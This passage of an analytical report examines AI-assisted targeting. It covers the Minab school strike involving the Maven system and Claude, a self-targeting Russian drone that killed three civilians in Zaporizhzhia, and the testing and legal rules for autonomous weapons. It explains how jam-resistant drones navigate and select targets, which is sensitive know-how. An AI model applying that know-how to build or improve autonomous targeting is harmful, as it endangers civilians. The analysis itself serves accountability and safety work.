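2. Recognition software assigns objects in the data to classes.
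3. The system suggests possible targets and ranks them.
4. For each target, it proposes a unit, a weapon and a plan of attack.
5. People review the proposal and decide whether to attack.

During the Iran campaign, Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, whereas The New York Times (2026) writes that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

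A fixed site such as a naval base goes through a slower targeting process than a truck on a road. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that US Central Command, which ran the war, keeps a list of such sites compiled over decades, and that military lawyers examine it. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Maven's recognition software is mostly meant for unknown or moving targets, so its accuracy matters little for a building already on the list.

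Arab News reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The quality of those decisions still depends on the information those people have.

### The accuracy figures from 2021 and 2024

The best-known figures for Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times, they show that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times was still citing these figures in March 2026, and no newer ones appear to be public. The software has probably changed a great deal since 2024, so the figures are not a reliable guide to its current accuracy.

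The accuracy figures for Maven are hard to interpret even as a record of past performance, because the errors could be mostly missed targets or mostly civilian objects marked as military. Nobody has published Maven's false positive rate.

In a 2021 Air Force experiment, developers fed an experimental target recogniser data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. It did well in perfect conditions, but its performance collapsed after a subtle change in the viewing angle, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said that it was right about 25% of the time but 90% confident in its answers. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes him blaming the training data rather than the algorithm. Military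 Times describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test.

The drop in accuracy is an ordinary covariate shift, since a missile is still a missile from another angle. The confidence is the more dangerous part. Engineers call a recogniser calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. With $s(x)$ for the score it gives its answer $f(x)$, this means that for every score $c$,

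$$\Pr[f(x) = y \mid s(x) = c] = c$$

Suppose a commander accepts only answers scored 0.8 or higher, and the recogniser scores all its answers at 0.9. The commander expects 10 errors among 100 accepted targets but gets 75. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove none of them. Developers can correct the scores by counting errors on labelled images from the new angle, but the correction holds only for conditions for which they have such images.

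### The strike on 28 February 2026

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab then started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, cites a teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Iran's education ministry said there were three missiles. Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school, but found that the attack struck at least five buildings in the compound.

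There is strong evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. People briefed on a preliminary US military investigation told the paper that investigators had also found the United States responsible.

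Death counts range from 156 to 182. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor, who in April replaced the official toll of 168 with a list of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and the Associated Press gives the group's full range as 157 to 168. A UN mission also reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, before most of these counts, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead, and The New York Times, citing Iranian officials, reported at least 175.

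The highest count is the sum of the 168 children and 14 adults that Iranian state media reported, according to Cohen's July article for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Since 168 had earlier been the toll for children and adults together, someone may have relabelled it as the number of children and then added the adults again. The counts near 157 have the best support because they are based on named people, but Airwars's count and the prosecutor's are not fully independent, since Airwars partly relied on checking the prosecutor's list against other sources.

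### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to The New York Times. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the school acquired a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reproduces an image from 1 December 2025 that shows people in front of the walled-off school. The school also had its own website.

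At least one American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

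The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore passed Central Command a code that labelled the school as a military target, and officers there used the agency's data to set the coordinates. One source told The Washington Post (2026) that the target list identified the building as a factory. When the agency's data are old, officers are supposed to check them against newer imagery or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. As of March, investigators had not established why nobody had caught the error.

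The usual explanation for the strike, outdated imagery, may be incomplete. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, but an image from 2019 would already have shown the wall. If the report is right, the label was older than the image, and planners either did not look at the image again or looked at it expecting to see a base.

Three sources told CNN that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, and called for someone to re-verify old intelligence. The sources are anonymous, but if they are right, the software had detected the outdated intelligence and people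 overrode the warnings.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The collapse of negotiations had left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 possible targets, according to the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. A former head of civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon told the Associated Press that staff cuts had also stopped work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected places.

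Several groups reviewed the target, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and Bloomberg's sources describe high confidence at every stage. Multiple reviews add much more protection when the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If five such reviewers each missed 20% of wrong targets, only about 1 wrong target in 3,000 would get past all five. But if all five start from the same database entry, a wrong entry can get past them nearly as easily as past one. A second Patriot battery's agreement in 2003 was weak confirmation for much the same reason.

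Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The reported facts support this. Recent images existed, an analyst had flagged the changes, and commanders had warnings, so checking the school was feasible unless there was no time. The US chose when to open the campaign, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not checking a fixed building.

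### Was AI to blame?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that ordinary human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources also blamed people. An article in Lawfare attributes the error to the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not that process uses AI. An earlier mistake gives these explanations some support. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the bombing of the embassy killed three people.

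Bloomberg's September report emphasized the software's role more. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Bloomberg attributed the strike to flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI, and found that some Central Command staff had depended too much on Maven to select targets. The New Indian Express adds that some of them expected Maven to spot inconsistent or outdated intelligence. EconoTimes writes that Bloomberg also reported Maven had recommended the site. The military's investigator had submitted a report in April, so Bloomberg's sources may have known more than those who spoke in March, but they too were describing an unpublished document.

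Palantir has replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account. If Central Command's staff assumed that Maven checked its data, and Palantir assumed that the military did, then nobody was checking the data, even though the software worked as designed. This would be an unusual form of automation bias, in which people relied on software for a task it was not designed to do. Palantir has since developed tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it.

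The Pentagon has said little. A defence official told CNN in July that the investigation was continuing. Another US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. President Trump first blamed Iran, said in June "I don't think it was us", and later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake could have been the cause. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

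Several facts that matter to engineers are therefore missing. Maven may have recommended the school because its own software picked out the building, or only because the building was already on the list. In the first case the recogniser needs work, but in the second even a perfect recogniser would have made no difference. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting (an optional check of the intelligence behind a target) or asked for the comparison of old and new images. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding.

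In the opinion piece *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026), who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, writes that the department was asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been involved. Investigators could answer such questions if a log recorded which program proposed each target, which data it used, and who changed or approved the target.

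### Right about the image, wrong about the building

Whatever Maven did at Minab, the case exposes a limit on any recogniser. Let $x_0$ be the image behind a building's label, $y_0$ the building's true use when the satellite took the image, and $y_t$ its use at the time of the attack. The label $f(x_0)$ can be wrong about the present only if it was wrong about the image or the use has changed since, so

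$$\Pr[f(x_0) \neq y_t] \leq \Pr[f(x_0) \neq y_0] + \Pr[y_0 \neq y_t]$$

An accuracy test measures the first term on the right. The second term depends on how old the image is and how often buildings change use, so improving the recogniser does not reduce it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser misreads 1% of images and that 2% of the remaining military sites on a list become civilian each year. About 0.2% of the labels would be out of date after one month, and about 13% after seven years, or 130 sites on a list of 1,000. At that point, a perfect recogniser would lower the upper limit on the error rate only from 14% to 13%, while a new image of every site would lower it to about 1%.

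The result depends heavily on the invented 2%. If only 0.1% of sites changed each year, about seven labels in 1,000 would be wrong after seven years. An army could estimate how many of its labels are out of date by picking 200 old entries at random, ordering new images and having analysts who have not seen the old labels classify the buildings. If none had changed, the army could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of its entries were out of date, which still allows up to 15 wrong labels in a list of 1,000.

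An out-of-distribution detector would not flag an old image of a naval base, and a well-calibrated recogniser would correctly assign high confidence to what the image shows. The 2021 recogniser, by contrast, received data that differed from its training data, which a detector might have flagged.

This is a fair argument for weapons that carry their own recognition software. A missile sent to stored coordinates flies there regardless of what is there now, whereas a drone with a camera has a current view. But the drone would have to recognise a school within seconds, perhaps through smoke, and give a playground more weight than a stored label reading "naval base".

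### Checks on the age and origin of data

The simplest safeguard is to store with every label the date on which someone last confirmed the building's use from new evidence, rather than the date of the last edit or review. Otherwise a building like the one in Minab, which staff reviewed several times, could look freshly checked. How old a confirmation can be depends on the target. A sighting of a truck may be useless after ten minutes, while a month-old confirmation might be recent enough for a barracks.

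Age, unlike civilian status, is something software can measure, so runtime assurance can enforce a limit on it. With $A$ for the age of the last confirmation and $A_{\max}$ for the limit, the condition is

$$h = A_{\max} - A \geq 0$$

The software would not release coordinates while $h$ was negative. CNN's report suggests that a warning is not enough, because a person in a hurry can dismiss it. Commanders would probably insist on a way to override the block, but the system could require a named officer to give a reason for each target. Doing that for 1,000 targets at once is much harder than ignoring a general warning.

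Such a rule need not stop a campaign. If an analyst could confirm a fixed target in one hour, 50 analysts could confirm 1,000 targets with 20 hours of work each. The one-hour figure is a guess and difficult sites would take longer, but The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the regional commands.

A new image helps only if a person or program detects what has changed. Change-detection software lines up two images of the same place and marks the differences, which at Minab would have included a wall, new entrances and a sports field. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, because it could have studied the imagery more closely or found the school through an internet search. But NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports a November 2026 test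 by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 plain requests (69%), while OpenAI's models never did. The images dated from 2024 and 2025 and showed the wall, so recent imagery did not ensure a correct answer. The test left out human and legal checks, and it is not evidence that any model selected the school in February.

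The origin of a label matters as much as its age. If three databases list a building as a base but two of them copied the third, they provide only one piece of evidence. A system that records where each label came from can count such copies once. It can also search other tools for contrary evidence and, if it finds any, hold the target until someone resolves the conflict. The analyst's 2019 note would have triggered such a hold, but only if the tool that contained it had been connected to the target database.

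The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want target coordinates automatically checked against public maps, with a person reviewing the case if a school or clinic appears there. This would probably have flagged the Minab school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. An enemy could add invented schools to public maps around its bases, so a match should lead to a closer look rather than automatic protection. The lack of a match should be treated as only weak evidence that no school is there, because many village schools are not on any map.

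## A self-targeting drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and let its onboard software choose what to hit there, whereas people had reviewed the target at Minab before the missile was launched. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could call it back. It struck a building on the way, and the explosion killed three civilians.

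The New York Times reconstructed the attack in August from the accounts of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington research institute CSIS, told the paper that this was the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians.

### The attack of 6 July

The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft of plywood, foam and aluminium tubing that carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive. The first model cost about $300, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026).

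Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the station, where the software was to pick out an object such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

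The first reports differed from the later account. Pryamyi's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* cites the regional governor as saying that the drone hit the station's grounds, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy. Drones attacked several petrol stations in the city that day, so early reports may have confused one strike with another. The later account deserves more weight because it comes from people who examined the wreckage.

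### Why jamming favours onboard guidance

The pilot of a remote-controlled drone needs one radio link to receive its video and another to send commands. A jammer drowns these signals in noise and can do the same to the weak signals from navigation satellites. Engineers on both sides have responded by automating more of the pilot's work on board the drone.

Automation began with the last part of the flight. A pilot selects a target in the video, and software stores its appearance and steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from June 2025, dates both sides' growing work on such drones to at least mid-2023 and says the drones still could not distinguish targets without a person. Bondar describes an early Molniya of this type, which followed a moving object that stood out from its background but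 did not classify it as a tank or a bus. The software could lose the target or start following something else, but a person had seen and chosen the original target.

This kind of guidance is no help if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found a target. A drone that does without the link altogether has to find its own way and its own target. For navigation, the Zaporizhzhia drones carried stored images of the terrain. The details of the Russian software are not public, but a common method compares the camera's picture $I$ with the piece of the stored map, $M_p$, around each possible position $p$, and takes the best match as the drone's position:

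$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \text{corr}(I, M_p)$$

The correlation is highest where the light and dark areas of the two pictures line up. Snow or bomb damage can weaken the match, so this kind of navigation is also vulnerable to distribution shift.

Near the target, a recogniser takes over. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser on electronic warfare, says in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) that an operator can order such a drone to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it detects. The drone then attacks a particular building that no person has looked at.

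### From the V2U to the Molniya

Russia tried this first with another drone, the V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, but those from October and November had no means of communication. According to Bondar, the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely available object-recognition network, on a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia.

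The technology then moved to a much more common drone, the Molniya. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets. In February 2026, Beskrestnov found a recognition computer on a Molniya that still had a modem, and could not tell what it was for, according to Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026). On 1 July he reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. Two days later he warned that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer gave protection, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026). Many of these detectors pick up a drone's radio signals, so they give people on the ground no warning of a drone that transmits nothing.

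### How strong is the evidence of autonomy?

Investigators inferred that the drone was autonomous from three main findings. The recovered drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator, and air-defence crews detected no radio signals from the group. The computers' unencrypted memory contained the terrain images and code that showed which classes of object the software had learned to recognise and attack.

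The lack of radio traffic is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable wouldn't transmit either, but its wreckage would normally include the cable, and the accounts mention none. The lack of radio traffic doesn't show that software was choosing targets, because a drone could also fly without radio to a point that people had marked on a map. The list of object classes distinguishes a self-targeting drone from a simple cruise missile, but it is the hardest part for outsiders to check. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were Jetson Orins, but a Jetson Orin could be running only the navigation.

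Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees the attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the Times did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes another Molniya with a different computer board, the FlyCore FC-202, so the drones may not all have been alike. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

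Observers have probably overestimated a drone's autonomy before. Reports said that software flew a Lancet's final approach in one strike, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is considerably better because it includes hardware and code as well as behaviour. I think it is strong evidence that no operator controlled the drone, and fairly strong evidence that its software was built to choose an object.

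It is much weaker evidence of what the software did on 6 July. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, told the Times, "Machines are making decisions to strike". That is a fair description of the design, but the drone crashed before it reached the station, and none of the accounts establishes whether the software had already picked a tank.

Bondar's statement also covers only "documented" cases. Bondar's April report says that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. These may have been injuries rather than deaths, but an earlier death could also have gone unrecognised if nobody examined the drone.

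### What failed and what may have worked

| Task | Who or what performed it | What happened on 6 July |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the petrol station | People | They sent the drone towards it |
| Finding the way | Software with stored terrain images | The drone came close to the station |
| Avoiding obstacles | Software | The drone hit a building |
| Picking an object to attack | Software trained on classes such as propane tanks | Unclear whether it picked one |
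| Checking for people nearby | Apparently nothing | Three people died near the wall |

A failure in flight killed these three people. Nobody has published its cause, but the design suggests that the drone may have misjudged a building's height or distance. A map made of overhead photographs shows where a building stands but doesn't directly give its height, and a drone with a single camera has to judge its distance from a wall by how the picture changes. Wind, a weak battery or an error in altitude could also have brought the drone in too low.

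The recogniser may have worked as its developers intended, and a recognition test would have given no warning of this crash. Better obstacle avoidance, perhaps with runtime assurance to keep the drone clear of mapped buildings, might have saved the people by the wall. But the drone would then have carried its explosive to the propane tanks of a petrol station in mid-afternoon, which could have killed more people.

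Reports of the code describe classes of object to attack but mention no check for people near them. It seems technically possible to make the drone hold fire whenever it detects anyone within the warhead's range, since Bondar writes that the V2U's software can recognise human activity. At a working petrol station this check would stop most daytime attacks, so an army that wanted to hit petrol stations would have little reason to install it. The check would also miss some people, as the detector did when the Marines evaded it in the Squad X test.

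Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in the Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, argues that a human pilot can hesitate or change course at the last moment and that a machine will never be capable of mercy. A pilot watching the video could have noticed the building or the people. But a pilot who notices civilians protects them only if he is willing to spare them, and the choice of target gives little reason to assume that.

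### A petrol station as a target

Petrol stations across Ukraine were attacked with several kinds of weapon that week. 24 Канал's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* reports that drones hit one in Sumy on 4 July and one in Kharkiv on 6 July. In Izium on 5 July, an attack that apparently used rocket artillery killed a 19-year-old petrol station worker. Earlier, Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia attacked Zaporizhzhia with drones and KAB bombs* described a fire at a station in Zaporizhzhia on 26 June, and according to Beskrestnov, V2Us had attacked stations in Kharkiv in May. The rockets at Izium needed no recogniser, so people clearly made the decision to attack petrol stations.

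An ordinary petrol station is a civilian object, though one that fuels army vehicles might meet the test for a military objective. Someone would have to establish that this particular station met the test, and the published accounts contain no evidence that anyone did. Even if it did, the attack would also have to be proportionate. A picture of a propane tank is not enough to determine whether the station is a military objective or whether attacking it would be proportionate.

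If developers put a protected class of object on the target list, a perfect recogniser marks every object in that class. Its false positive rate for the class is then 100%, but the developers would record every mark as a correct recognition. Making such a recogniser more robust to snow or smoke would make it more dangerous to civilians.

### Plastic sheeting and nets

People in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' recognition software. The tyres on Russian bombers serve the same purpose, but the sheeting protects a civilian object. If the software was trained on pictures of bare cylinders, slanted sheets may hide enough of a tank's outline to lower the recogniser's score.

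Nobody has published evidence that the sheeting works. Russian developers could photograph it and retrain the network, and if people put it only around propane tanks, it would help a drone find them. A drone that cannot find a tank may attack something else on its target list. The sheeting would have made no difference on 6 July, because the drone crashed before reaching the station.

The city has also put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Netting can catch a drone regardless of what its software recognises, so retraining the software does not defeat the netting, though a drone can fly around or over it.

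### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine is testing self-targeting weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had used a fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. That report is hard to reconcile with the Institute for the Study of War's 2025 statement that drones still needed people to distinguish targets, unless those quadcopters were rare exceptions or "autonomous" meant something narrower.

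Fuel storage looks much the same whether it supplies an army or a town, so whether these attacks were lawful also depends on what people knew about each site. Meduza and Gizmodo report no known civilian deaths from the Crimean tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because independent monitors have little access to occupied territory. Kyiv Independent's *June deadliest month for civilians in Ukraine since April 2022, UN says* (2026) notes that the UN cannot verify reports from there.

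### What a combat record can teach

Combat gives engineers data that no test range can provide, from the conditions in which the weapon has to work. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes small recognition models that developers can quickly retrain on battlefield images, and systems that lock onto targets up to 2 kilometres away. Bondar, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, says that drones with such software often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. These are useful measures of military success, but they don't cover errors against civilians.

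Even military success is hard to trace to its causes. The chance that a self-targeting drone hits what its operators wanted is a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr[\text{hit}] = \Pr[\text{arrives}] \times \Pr[\text{picks correctly} \mid \text{arrives}] \times \Pr[\text{strikes it} \mid \text{picks correctly}]$$

In an example with invented numbers, one drone model reaches the target area on half its flights, then picks the right object 90% of the time and strikes 90% of the objects it picks correctly. Another arrives 90% of the time but picks the right object only half the time, and also strikes 90% of those. Both hit their targets on about 40% of flights. The first needs better navigation, while the second attacks the wrong object on nearly half its flights. An army that only counts hits can't distinguish these problems, and a drone without a radio can't send back video showing what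 went wrong. Ukrainian investigators who recover an unexploded drone with unencrypted memory may learn more about its failed flight than the Russians who launched it.

The false positive rate is the number that matters for civilians. It is the number of protected objects the software marked as targets, divided by the number of protected objects it examined. Combat reveals only part of the numerator, because a drone that wrongly marks five buses can dive at only one of them, and investigators may never learn why it did. The denominator is usually missing because nobody records the buses and houses that a drone passed over without attacking. Ten known attacks on protected objects would mean a rate of at least 1% if the drones had examined 1,000 such objects, but at least 0.01% if they had examined 100,000.

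Public casualty records do not supply the missing information. Interfax-Ukraine's *Місія ООН повідомила про найбільшу за місяць кількість загиблих і поранених цивільних* (2026) reports the UN's count for July, when short-range drones near the front killed at least 111 civilians and injured 710. The UN sorts these casualties by type of weapon, not by whether a person or software chose the target. Incident databases can even misreport what happened. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry written by AI, describes the drone as selecting and striking the petrol station, so anyone who used it to measure target recognition would count a crash as a success.

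An army could collect the missing data without attacking anyone. Bondar describes a reconnaissance version of the V2U that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. If such a drone ran the same recogniser and recorded everything it would have attacked, analysts could label the images and count how many of the targets were protected objects. They would still need other intelligence to decide which trucks and buildings were protected.

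## What testing would have to show before a machine's discrimination is relied on

Combat records rarely show how often a weapon's software marks protected people and objects as targets, so a commander who wants to know this before an attack has to rely on tests. US policy requires tests of autonomous weapons, and international law requires a legal review of new ones. But neither sets a maximum error rate or a method for deciding whether a test result from one place applies in another.

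### What Directive 3000.09 and Article 36 require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for "rigorous" verification and validation of hardware and software, and for "realistic" developmental and operational testing. Verification checks that the system matches its specification, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. Developmental tests help engineers find faults, while in operational tests ordinary troops use the system in conditions meant to resemble war.

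These measures must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A Department of Defense summary adds that the weapon must have shown its performance "under realistic conditions".

The 2012 version said that testing should "ensure" these things, and Scharre (2023) calls the newer wording a softer requirement. The newer wording is also more accurate, since no finite number of tests can ensure anything about a learned recogniser. But it does not quantify "sufficient", so a developer with 30 trials and one with 30,000 could both claim to have met the requirement. Senior officials also review many autonomous weapons, but they can waive that review, and Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit the waivers. It also noted that the directive does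 not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of systems that use AI. The department's later guidebook (2025) recommends adversarial testing, runtime assurance, testing throughout a system's life, stating risks as numbers, and certifying a system for particular tasks. Certification by task is a good idea because it ties the evidence to a stated use instead of to the weapon in general.

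Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no test method, and states need not publish their reviews. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Legal reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use. That works well for a rifle, which fires much the same way from place to place, but whether a self-targeting drone is acceptable may depend on where it is used. The same recogniser might be accurate enough for open desert and indiscriminate in a town, so reviewers need error rates for each kind of place rather than a single accuracy figure.

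### The directive's rewrite and the Geneva talks

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026, in memorandum NSPM-11. The Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Pentagon had 90 days to finish the update and must then review the directive every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

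The memorandum also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", so it does not reject testing. But to move faster, officials could weaken the requirement without changing its wording, by accepting fewer trials as enough for "sufficient confidence". In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego was worried about unintended harm to American and allied troops.

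Other policies have moved towards more autonomy. In January 2026 the defense secretary told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In April the military revised its targeting doctrine. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a new chapter that describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

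International rules are developing more slowly. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on firm rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to the weaker outcome. The convention works by consensus, so any single member can block an agreement.

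The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a way to identify them. For target selection, a weapon could sensibly be called unpredictable if nobody can predict its error rate for the attack in question.

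### Why a test result needs robustness or confinement

Before relying on a machine to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects, a commander needs to know what the tests imply about the attack at hand. The argument that robustness is a precondition goes like this:

1. To rely on a machine's discrimination in an attack, a commander needs good grounds for predicting how often it will err in that attack.
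2. For a learned recogniser, those grounds come from tests.
3. Tests support the prediction only if performance carries over to the conditions of the attack, or if the attack stays within the conditions tested.
4. Without robustness or confinement to tested conditions, therefore, the commander has no good grounds for relying on the machine.

A commander who does not know whether a weapon wrongly marks one civilian in 10,000 or one in three as a target can hardly claim to be directing it at military objectives. This supports step 1, even though the law of war requires feasible precautions and its wording does not mention predicting error rates.

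Step 2 is weaker for older weapons. Engineers can predict much of what the radar-homing Harpy will do from its simple tracking rule, though they cannot tell from that rule whether a radar stands beside a hospital. Nobody can similarly work out a network's error rate from its millions of adjustable numbers. Combat experience can supplement tests, but only if the army finds out what the weapon misidentified.

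A little algebra shows what step 3 involves. Let $e$ be the false positive rate in tested conditions and $r$ the rate in untested ones. If a share $s$ of the protected people and objects that the weapon meets are in untested conditions, the rate in the attack is

$$e_{\text{attack}} = (1-s)\,e + s\,r$$

Suppose tests have established that the error rate in tested conditions, $e$, is 0.1%, but 5% of the civilians in an attack are in conditions the tests left out. If nothing is known about the error rate in those untested conditions, $r$, it could be as high as 100%, and the overall rate could be 5.1%. More testing in the old conditions would hardly help, because the overall rate could still be 5% even if $e$ were zero. Evidence of robustness lowers the plausible values of $r$. An operating envelope reduces $s$, the share of civilians in untested conditions, by keeping the weapon out of those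 conditions.

### How many trials it takes

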